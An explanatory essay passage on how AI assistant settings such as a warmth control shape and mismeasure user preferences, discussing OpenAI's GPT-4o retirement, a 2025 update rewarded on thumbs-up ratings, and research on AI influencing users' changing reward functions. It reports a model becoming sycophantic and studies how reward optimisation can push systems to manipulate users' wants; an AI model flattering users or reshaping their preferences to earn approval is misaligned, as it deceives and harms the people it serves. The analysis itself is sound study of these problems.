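To get some evidence about which kind of case this is, researchers could give Ruth the blind comparison of warm and neutral replies on several days, some when she is anxious and some when she isn't. If she picks the warm reply nearly every time, she has a preference that a default might hide. If her choice depends on her mood, she likes each tone at different times, which a control with a single position can't represent.

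### From preference to value

Even if Ruth had a settled preference for More, we still wouldn't know whether she values warmth. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, revealed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel sees some merit in revealed preferences, because an AI can observe behaviour and respond to it as it happens, but raises several objections to relying on them alone.

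The most basic problem is that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Ruth might set Warmth to More because she believes people learn best from kind teachers, because she is lonely, or because neutral replies remind her of an old boss. A control with three positions can't distinguish between these reasons. Behaviour also gives little information about what people want in situations that rarely come up. Someone who sets Warmth to Less for help with spreadsheets hasn't shown what she would want when her father falls ill.

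People also prefer some things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or impatience. And they have preferences about other people. A manager who sets his team's shared assistant to Cynical shows what tone he wants his staff to work with, but his choice is no evidence of what tone they want.

Gabriel's last objection is that preferences adapt to what is available. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that someone who has had few opportunities and little hope may be more easily "reconciled to deprivations" than someone luckier. Tone matters far less than poverty, but people could adapt to it in a similar way. One of the customizers in Skjuve and colleagues' survey repeatedly asked an AI to stop flattering and found the behavior hard to change. If that person gave up and eventually stopped minding, their settings would look like those of someone who had always been content with flattery.

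An AI could avoid some of these problems by following the preferences Ruth would have if she knew the facts and reasoned well about how to get what she wants. But Gabriel notes that, on David Hume's view of reason, a fully informed person can still want something bad for her. Ruth could know for certain that More makes her rehearse less and still want it. Looking only at what is good for her wouldn't help either, because Less might serve her interests best even if she neither preferred it nor cared about directness. For Gabriel, values concern what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, and in practice an AI can only follow someone's beliefs about that. So evidence about Ruth's values has to include evidence about her judgements.

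A researcher can start by asking for her reasons. If she says that warm replies calm her down, the researcher can ask whether she would still want them if she were already calm. If not, warmth is a means to an end for her, and calm or good preparation is closer to what she values. Her explanations need some checking, because participants in the choice-blindness experiments fluently defended choices they had never made. One useful check is to ask how an assistant should talk to her friend Dan before his interview, since she has no choice of her own to defend there.

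Stability is also useful evidence, especially when the preference appears outside the menu where the user first expressed it. If Ruth values encouragement, she should tend to look for it in a human tutor, offer it when she helps a colleague, and be willing to give something up for it, such as a faster reply. A preference that disappears when the default setting changes is unlikely to be a value. Stability isn't enough by itself, though, because people can regard even a lasting want as a weakness. A preference that changes may also have been a value, since Ruth might stop caring about encouragement because she has learned something. Her reasons would show whether she had.

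Ruth's wish for warm replies is a value, and not just a long-standing craving, if she endorses it on reflection. A researcher could ask her whether she is glad to want warm replies or would rather lose the taste for them. The objection about Joe and the mirror applies here too, so the researcher should ask more than once. Ruth could answer on the evening before the interview, when she is nervous, and again a week after it, when she knows how well she did. If she endorses warmth the first time and regrets it the second, she probably values both comfort and honest preparation and hasn't settled how to balance them. The researcher should record both answers and not treat the calmer one as her true view.

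Suppose instead that she says, both before and after failing to get the job, that people do their best work when nobody makes them feel stupid, and that she has also chosen a gentle tutor over a blunt one. That would be good evidence of a value, far better than her setting. But she has described respect, which a blunt assistant could show her and a gushing one might not. She may have picked More because it was the closest option available.

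## How companies use settings data to decide what to offer next

Ruth may have set Warmth to More because it was the closest option to being treated with respect, but her account records only the setting. OpenAI can add up millions of such records, interpret the total as demand for warmth, and use it to decide on the next default, menu or model. Anything that distorted users' choices, such as a default or a missing control, can then carry over into the new menu they choose from.

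Part of this cycle can run without anyone at the company reading the data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company continuously trained ChatGPT's router on signals that included when users switched models. Free users couldn't send that signal because they had no model picker, but the router also chose models for them until OpenAI removed automatic routing from their accounts.

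The evidence on this cycle comes from AI products rather than consumer goods, but nearly all of it concerns OpenAI. Much of it consists of the company's own accounts and journalists' interviews with its staff.

### Two rounds with a warmth control

Suppose 100 people use an assistant with a Warmth control, and 30 of them want less warmth than the default. Only 10 of them find the control and select Less. The company sees 90 per cent of its users on Default and assumes they are satisfied. Because so few people selected Less, it decides the assistant could be warmer and raises the default.

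The Less setting is relative to the default, so the 10 people using it now get warmer replies too, and six of them switch to another assistant. Four of the 20 who never found the control also leave. Of the other 16, eight grow to like the new tone and eight put up with it. The new default is also too warm for 15 of the 70 people who had been content. Five of them find the control, and the other 10 put up with the tone.

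| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 90 |
| On Less | 10 | 9 |
| On Default and content | 70 | 63 |
| On Default but wanting less warmth | 20 | 18 |
| Share of users on Default | 90% | 90% |

The company again sees 90 per cent on Default, so it makes the default warmer a second time. It has lost 10 users, but it could easily miss that if new people are signing up. The eight who got used to the warmth are even harder to detect. They would now pick a warm reply in a blind comparison, which would look like evidence that the company was right about them all along.

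If all 15 of the newly dissatisfied users had found the control, the share on Default would have dropped to 79 per cent, and the company might have stopped. The company could also have asked a random sample of users whether they wanted less warmth than the default. About 30 per cent would have said yes in either round.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and four other models in ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that users got no notice period. Many protested, and the next day Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman admitting that the company had "underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

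At first, subscribers had to turn on a setting called "show legacy models" to find GPT-4o. Days later, OpenAI put it in the model picker for everyone who paid for one of the main plans, but not for free users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

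### What the 0.1 per cent depends on

The percentage covers all ChatGPT users, most of whom couldn't select GPT-4o. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says only people paying at least $20 a month had access. They also had to select the model in a submenu for each new chat. Subscribers who forgot would have gotten another model, even if they preferred GPT-4o.

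OpenAI didn't say how many people the 0.1 per cent represented. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the number at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. If OpenAI calculated the 0.1 per cent from weekly users, that would be about 900,000 people.

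Dividing these estimates by 50 million gives a rough share of subscribers who chose GPT-4o on a given day:

100,000 ÷ 50 million = 0.2%

900,000 ÷ 50 million = 1.8%

The subscriber count isn't quite the right number to divide by, because it leaves out business accounts and may include people on cheaper plans without access. Still, the calculation partly supports OpenAI, because even the higher figure means fewer than 2 in 100 subscribers used GPT-4o on a typical day.

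A daily figure also undercounts occasional users. Someone who used GPT-4o for creative writing twice a week would appear in the figure on only two days out of seven. Users who selected GPT-4o also didn't always get it. From October 2025, OpenAI sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user had selected another non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o. This may well have protected people, but it also gave those who wanted GPT-4o for emotional support less reason to select it.

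None of this shows that free users wanted GPT-4o. Far more people had used it when it was the default, but that wasn't good evidence of a preference either. To measure demand, OpenAI could have given a random sample of free users a one-tap choice between the two models, then kept each user's choice in place.

OpenAI used similar reasoning again in May 2026, when it announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 because of their "limited usage". Only paying users could reach these models, through the model settings, according to the same announcement. That month OpenAI also replaced the default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, and let paying users keep the old one for three months, Axios reported. A fixed period at least doesn't depend on how many people find the old model.

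### OpenAI's other reasons for retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI had better reasons for retiring GPT-4o than the usage figure. It said that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used, and that it had already acted on feedback from GPT-4o's users. Some Plus and Pro subscribers had said they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. OpenAI responded by changing the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and pointed users to the Friendly preset and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

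Safety was another reason. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company, some over suicides and mental breakdowns among ChatGPT users. If safety was the deciding reason, low usage was irrelevant, because removing a harmful model is more urgent when millions of people choose it.

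The Warmth control could replace only part of what people had lost. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* describes an analysis by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University of nearly 1,500 posts from the August protest. Over a third of the users treated the chatbot as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion. Someone who misses a particular companion may not be satisfied with a warmer version of a different one. If many of these users set Warmth to More after the retirement, OpenAI could wrongly conclude that warmth was all they had missed. Some users tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's developer service, where GPT-4o was still available.

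### The April 2025 update

OpenAI had already misread its users' approval once that year. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people, encourage impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

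OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update changed training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

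Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that users preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

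The users' ratings may have been sincere. If ChatGPT tells Ruth that her weakest interview answer is brilliant, she may enjoy it and press thumbs-up. But her rating applies to only one reply, and OpenAI needed to know whether she wanted an assistant that praised everything she wrote. Even if she came back the next day, OpenAI still wouldn't know. Early approval can also fade, as it did for relationship-seeking AI in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial.

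OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests looked good. It also promised a choice of several default personalities, so Ruth's presets are partly a result of this episode. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies then fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent with GPT-5, although OpenAI acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction.

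The pressure to please users continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that Altman later called for "better use of user signals". That could mean collecting more thumbs-up data or asking people months later whether the assistant had helped.

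### How a preset affected people who never chose it

Even a preset that few people use can change the next model for everyone. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins partly to training for the Nerdy preset. A reward signal meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style had also favoured metaphors about creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times the rate in its other responses.

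OpenAI gave the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also reused some of the model's own replies as training examples, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy preset, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy preset.

A slight increase in flattery would be much harder to find than mentions of goblins, which are easy to search for. If the Friendly preset had a similar side effect, people who had never selected it might get a warmer default, and some would grow used to it. Their later choices would then look like evidence that users want warmth.

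### When the AI can change what it is rewarded for

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction sounds like a cure for short-term flattery. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why it may not be enough. Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, actions the AI can take, a rule for how those actions change the state, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the person's reward function change as well. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

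M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ. T gives the probability of each next state and next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action. The AI's behaviour can therefore affect how the person will judge it later.

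Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, the total reaches +100 by the third step. Over any longer period, the system does best by converting him, even though he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize engagement over time have a similar objective.

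A system that always used Bob's original scores would leave him alone if he started as a sceptic. But if he started as a believer, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to restore his belief if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, an assistant trained on the ratings Ruth gave in her nervous first week might keep reassuring her long after she began to want criticism.

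Adding up rewards over a longer period discourages clickbait, which gets an immediate response but reduces trust later. OpenAI's emphasis on long-term satisfaction should likewise discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But a longer period also makes it more worthwhile for a system to influence people slowly. For a simple case in which a person can change from one reward function to another but not back, Carroll and colleagues prove that a system maximizing real-time reward over a long enough period will always bring about the change if the person's average reward would be higher afterward than it could be without it. By that measure, the eight people who came to like the warmer default would count as a success.

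Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a cost in each.

| Objective | Which wants count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's wants at each moment | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's wants at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so it gives even more freedom to influence people |
| Initial reward | The person's wants at the start | Can lock in those wants or leave the person unhappy later |
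| Natural shifts reward | The wants the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their wants, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Wants at each moment, if the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Wants at the next step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
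| Privileged reward | One set of wants judged to be correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wants the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better under one reward function without becoming worse under another. If a lifelong sceptic and a committed believer would both rather have an AI than not, the AI may act, but its designers may find few policies that both would accept.

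Ordinary training on human ratings is similar to the final-reward objective, because people judge a reply after it has had a chance to persuade or flatter them. Three of the alternatives, including ParetoUD, compare the AI with one that does nothing. This comparison is hard to apply to a Warmth control, because every reply has some tone, even under OpenAI's default setting.

The examples are deliberately simple. They prove that each objective can fail, but not that any company's products fail in that way, and the comparison with real training methods involves further simplifications. The reward functions also don't directly represent what people think of being influenced, such as whether Ruth is glad that she came to like warmth.

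### Complaints, requests and competition

OpenAI has often acted on information other than settings data. It restored GPT-4o within days after users protested. Complaints on social media exposed the April update's flattery, which the user tests had missed. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant's replies, although ChatGPT's menu has no control for them. Earlier that month, it had said that GPT-5.3 Instant reflected user feedback about tone and conversational flow. The company also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, partly in response to public input.

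A company could learn still more from conversations. If thousands of people write "stop complimenting me", the company has evidence of a want that no setting recorded. The count would still leave out people who don't know they can ask or have given up asking.

Companies also lose users to competitors when they guess wrong about what users want. In December 2025, Newsday reported that Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that losing subscribers remained a problem. But people leave for many reasons, and the same report says Anthropic had gained ground in coding and among business customers, who may not care much about warmth. Competition could even push companies towards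 flattery if flattery brings people back each day.

People protest mostly when they feel strongly. More than 20,000 people signed petitions to save GPT-4o, but few would sign one asking for slightly less warmth. In the invented example, most of the 18 people who put up with the warmer default would probably never complain or leave, so the company would have to ask them what they prefer.

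## When a menu's influence on wants is acceptable

Asking users what they prefer wouldn't stop OpenAI from influencing them, because someone has to word the question, and every menu has a default and leaves some options out. Even if OpenAI removed all the controls, people would grow used to the one tone that remained. Since some influence is unavoidable, critics can't object to influence as such and have to say which kinds are unacceptable.

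Suppose a simplified menu has a Warmth control with the usual three positions but no control for how readily the assistant disagrees, and the assistant rarely disagrees unless pressed. Ruth sets Warmth to More in her first week. A year later, she prefers warm replies from any assistant and no longer wishes one would point out flaws in her interview answers.

Whether a menu's influence on wants is acceptable depends on the standard used. Four of the five standards below come from philosophy and welfare economics, where the usual examples are health plans, advertising and upbringing, so applying them to a chatbot is an extrapolation. The fifth, which is based on an AI's role, comes from work on AI.

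### Better off, as judged by the user

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say they want to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden notes that they explicitly reject the planner's own judgement as the criterion. Applied to a menu, this means OpenAI needs to know only whether Ruth thinks she is better off, so it doesn't need a theory of good advice.

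But after a year, the menu has partly shaped Ruth's opinion. Sunstein (2024) raises this problem by asking whether the judgements that count are those people make before a nudge or after it, and what to do if the nudge makes people like an outcome they wouldn't have sought. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who starts by default on a cheap Bronze health plan and has no interest in switching. Had she started on a different plan, she would have been just as content.

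According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), Sugden answers that before and after is the wrong distinction. If Mary's preference depends on her starting plan, it can't be used to decide which starting plan to give her. Asking Ruth whether she likes the menu that gave her a taste for warmth is circular in the same way. Sunstein can appeal instead to her welfare, which her preferences may measure badly, but Sugden objects that this could let the nudger's own interests influence the decision. The objection has some force when the nudger is a company that benefits from frequent visits.

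A narrower reading of the standard avoids the circularity by covering only people who already recognize that they have a self-control problem, such as a smoker who wants to quit. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019) reports Sugden's view that such problems are relatively rare. Sugden (2017) also argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the standard and would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either. Ruth may be one of the rare cases. She suspected from the start that encouragement makes her stop rehearsing, so the menu has made her worse off by her own judgement, which the menu didn't create.

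Other users never had that suspicion, but they may still judge some things the same way before and after. Most people who practise for interviews want the job both at the start of the year and at the end, so at either time they would count it as a loss if a year without criticism made them worse at interviews. This standard can therefore show that the menu is bad if it makes people miss out on jobs, but not whether they were right to lose interest in criticism.

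### How the want came about

Another approach is to look at how Ruth came to want what she wants. Elster, in *Sour grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), uses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If all that matters is whether wants are satisfied, the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. OpenAI would be relying on the same kind of reason if it left out a disagreement control because hardly anyone seemed to miss one.

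Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. He contrasts them with character planning, in which someone who knows her options are limited deliberately learns to want what she can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never defines the difference precisely. The difference can't simply be that adaptation is unconscious, because people seldom cultivate hunger or a wish to sleep on purpose either, and nobody thinks less of those wants.

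Colburn's own test is whether the influence is covert, meaning that it explains the want only while the person doesn't know about it. In one example, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience wants some in the interval. Anyone who learns why must either find another reason to want ice cream or disown the craving. The fox, too, couldn't keep believing the grapes were sour if he knew where the belief came from.

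This test gives different results for Ruth's two changes. She can learn that a year of warm replies gave her a taste for them and still like them, just as people can know that they like spicy food because they grew up with it. Her loss of interest in criticism is more suspect. If she gave up on a chatbot's objections because the menu offered no way to get them, but tells herself they would be worthless anyway, she probably wouldn't keep believing that once she learned why she gave up.

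The philosopher John Christman instead asks whether the person would have resisted the desire's development. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes his conditions. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. In her first week, Ruth would probably have accepted a growing taste for warmth, but she would have resisted losing interest in her own weak answers.

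Resistance can be misleading, though. A child who fought every swimming lesson may grow up to love swimming, and that love seems no less her own. Christman later asked whether a person would feel alienated from a want after reflecting on how it developed. This test handles the swimmer better, but it relies on the judgment of someone whom that history has already shaped.

### Endorsement on reflection

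Some philosophers ask only whether Ruth approves of her want now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes Harry Frankfurt's influential version, in which people act autonomously if they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire they act on. Everyone acquires some tastes by accident, and under this standard people can keep the ones they approve of. Neither a company nor a philosopher may overrule Ruth once she has thought the matter through.

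But her approval can have a bad history too. Colburn retells Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she did. The wish looks like indoctrination, while the reluctance seems to be her own. If she has to check the wish by reflecting on it, she will have to check that reflection too, and so on without end. Ruth has a further problem, because if she wonders whether she needs more criticism, she may well discuss it with the assistant, which will probably agree with whatever she is inclined to think.

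Ruth could settle part of the question in advance. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about how their preferences form. At sign-up, Ruth might be happy for her tastes to shift as she tries things, but not because a company made the alternatives hard to find. The paper cites Thaler's term "sludge" for needless obstacles that serve the designer. A company that built a disagreement control and then hid it to keep people chatting would be using sludge. Leaving the control out because nobody thought of it is more forgivable, even if the effect on Ruth is the same.

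If a menu's influence is judged by whether users endorse it, the same menu can be acceptable for one user and unacceptable for another, yet the company has to offer both of them the same one. Dan might use the assistant for recipes, get plenty of arguments from his colleagues, and be glad that the assistant doesn't challenge him. Ruth might realize, while talking to a friend, that she misses being challenged.

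### The range of opportunity

Sugden proposes setting preferences aside and judging a menu by what it allows people to choose, regardless of what they pick. His proposal grew out of the criticism of preference purification, which Thoma (2020) calls powerful in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*.

If the company adds a disagreement control, Ruth benefits whether or not her tastes have changed over the year. In her first week she could have turned disagreement up. A year later she can ignore the control, or use it later if she changes her mind. This argument isn't circular, because it doesn't require anyone to measure her tastes.

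The standard is less useful for judging defaults, because two menus with identical options offer the same range even if one starts everyone on More and most people stay there. It also requires a way to compare ranges. Adding five warmth levels would lengthen the menu more than adding one disagreement control, but most people would probably say that the control added more. That judgment relies on a view about what matters to users, which Sugden's approach was meant to avoid.

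It is also unclear which options count. Sugden developed these ideas in a book that defends the market, so they might include every assistant Ruth could use, not just one company's menu. In that case, if a competitor's assistant argues back, Ruth already has the opportunity to choose one that does. This argument weakens as her current assistant accumulates memories of her, because switching then means starting again.

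### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also reject preferences as what an AI should ultimately serve. If Ruth's tastes had changed because she learned something, the AI could follow the better-informed ones. But if they adapted to what was available, the new tastes are no better informed than the old ones, and an AI that optimizes for her current wants may manipulate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI should instead meet the standards of its role as a good assistant.

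On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It understands that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it leaves room for those values to change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them.

This gives the most definite answer about the simplified menu. A good interview coach, however kind, tells a client when an answer will lose her the job. The assistant should likewise point out serious mistakes at every warmth setting, without users needing a control for it. The missing control is a minor gap if the assistant does this on both More and Less, but if it keeps quiet on More, the menu is unacceptable even if Ruth is content.

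Companies already train models partly in this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the people who compare replies during training mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they would enjoy as users. Compared with those judgments, the thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's April 2025 update was a step towards raw preference.

The weak point is that the answer depends on who defines the role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant. Until it does, a company could call its product a companion and argue that agreeing with people is part of the job. Even among good coaches, some correct every mistake and others let small ones go.

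That disagreement matters more for how often the assistant argues about taste or judgement than for serious mistakes, which almost any account of a good assistant would cover. Users reasonably differ about the right frequency, so Sugden's standard is the better guide there. It favours adding a control rather than having the company pick one level for everyone.

### Whether limited control is real control

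A disagreement control would help Ruth only if it worked, and one of the customizers surveyed by Skjuve and colleagues found that written instructions against flattery barely worked. Skjuve and colleagues also worry more broadly about pseudo-autonomy, because users may be unable to tell what they configured from what was already there. A longer menu could then make matters worse by leaving people less inclined to question the parts they can't change.

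However, users with limited control over an AI can still make real choices. Some of the customizers used their control to move away from the default, including one who made the AI colder to "feel a bit more in control". Another recognized the limits of customization, writing that "beneath whatever shell I created, it's the same entity/system". About 70 per cent had changed their original setup after finding that they weren't happy with it. Skjuve and colleagues didn't observe how the AIs behaved, so it's unknown whether the changes worked.

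Pseudo-autonomy is a problem when people think they have more control than they do. A researcher could measure the difference between perceived and actual control by asking users which behaviours their settings will affect, then testing the assistant. A user who correctly expects choosing More to change only the tone has a small amount of real autonomy, but one who wrongly believes her settings have made the answers more accurate has none, at least over accuracy. Skjuve and colleagues recommend that companies tell users which behaviours they can customize and which they can't.

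### Limits on how far preferences may move

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose governing how AI systems change preferences, since no design can avoid changing them. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs at each moment depend on their previous state, what the AI does, and the "interaction structure", which covers how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input. A customization menu is part of this structure. They separate the structure from the AI's actions because designers and institutions choose it, and the separation makes it clearer who is responsible for its effects.

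They suggest five limits on an AI that is trying to improve someone's well-being:

- It shouldn't set her momentary wants, goals, identity and values against one another.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
- It shouldn't move her preferences too far or too fast.
- It shouldn't worsen factual errors that her preferences depend on.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

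The test here combines several of the standards above, which helps because each can rule out influence that another would allow. A menu that made Ruth content with flattery might pass the test of looking back, since she would judge it by her final preferences. But it would fail the limit on factual errors if it had also left her believing that her weak answers were strong.

Kanwal and Tran express the limit on movement as two conditions:

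Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Δ_t ≤ δ at every time t

Here Δ_t is the gap at time t between people's preferences with the AI and those they would have had under some baseline. B is the total influence allowed, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In an invented example, Ruth does a blind comparison every month and picks the warm reply 70 per cent of the time. She would have picked it 50 per cent of the time without an assistant and 65 per cent of the time with a friendly human tutor. Over 12 months, the gaps add up to 240 percentage points against the first baseline and 60 against the second. If B is 100, the menu fails when the baseline is no assistant and passes when it is a tutor. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the right baseline depends on context, and suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education.

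The formulas also have two odd effects. Because the gaps add up, a small change that lasts uses more of the allowance than a large one that soon fades, even if Ruth is glad of the lasting change. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap, so preferences could jump to just under the limit in a day.

The proposal is a sketch that offers its five limits as one possible set. It leaves open how to measure preferences and who should choose the thresholds. One of its practical suggestions needs no formula: requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. A control for headers and lists would then need much less scrutiny than one for warmth.

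### Changing the menu

Designers have several ways to reduce a menu's influence, but each brings in some influence of its own.

**Requiring an active choice.** The company could preselect nothing and ask every new user to pick a level of warmth. This removes the pull of the default, and the effect can be large. In 2009 David Laibson and other economists reported on a US firm that had required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its pension plan. Initial enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. In an AI menu, a required choice makes other features more important, such as which option is in the middle. It also forces people to choose even if they don't have a preference yet. An option to decide later would help them, although the company would still need to set a default in the meantime.

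**Previewing effects and trade-offs.** Sample replies beside each option would show Ruth what More means, so she wouldn't have to guess from the word or its place on the scale. But the designer chooses the samples, and a short preview favours replies that users like immediately. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, much of the early appeal of relationship-seeking AI faded within a month. The most useful sample would be a reply to a bad interview answer, because it would show whether a warm assistant still mentions the problem. The company would have to retest this after each update, or the preview could become inaccurate.

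A free-text instruction box lets users say what they want in their own words instead of the menu's. That matters for wants such as truthfulness, the most common request in the PRISM survey. The box doesn't help with wants that users don't think to mention, and any examples shown beside it will suggest some wants over others.

The AI can also influence what people write. Among the customizers Skjuve and colleagues studied, 41 per cent involved the AI in the process, often by asking it to improve their instructions. Others chose not to involve it because they didn't want to be influenced.

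Asking users again after weeks of use would give another chance to those who chose without knowing enough or never chose. Skjuve and colleagues found that most customizers revised their setup, which suggests that many users would have something to change. By then, however, the setting may have changed the taste Ruth uses to judge it.

The company could address this by asking her at sign-up what she wants help with, then showing her that answer alongside the later question. If she wrote "tell me which answers are weak" and hasn't received any criticism in two months, she can see the mismatch. The company could also let her try a different setting for a few days before she answers, so that she has something to compare. It would have to limit how often it asks, because people who find the question annoying may click whatever makes it go away.

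**Interviews about values.** An interviewer can start with what Ruth cares about and then work out which setting fits. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a chatbot interviewer built on GPT-4. They define values by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, excluding merely practical considerations. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second check reflects a value.

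The 500 participants were representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked a difficult request, such as a parent asking how to handle a son who won't do his homework, and discussed with a chatbot what an AI should consider in answering it. When someone offered a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked about similar choices they had made or about people they admired. It then summarized the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. The process took a median of 15 minutes. A card was reached by 97 per cent of participants, and 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process.

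The cards can distinguish between values that share a single name. Klingefjord and colleagues found that honesty covers several values, including qualifying claims to fit the evidence and speaking from the heart when it feels risky. Similarly, an interview might reveal that by "warmth" Ruth means being able to hear criticism without feeling stupid, which would suggest offering her a setting that is both kind and frank.

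An interview replaces the menu's influence with the interviewer's. GPT-4 generated the questions and the cards, and people can sincerely accept a flattering summary of themselves. In a later step, it generated stories in which a character moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the character had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. The study was about how an AI should answer everyone, so it didn't test whether interviews lead people to personal settings that suit them better.

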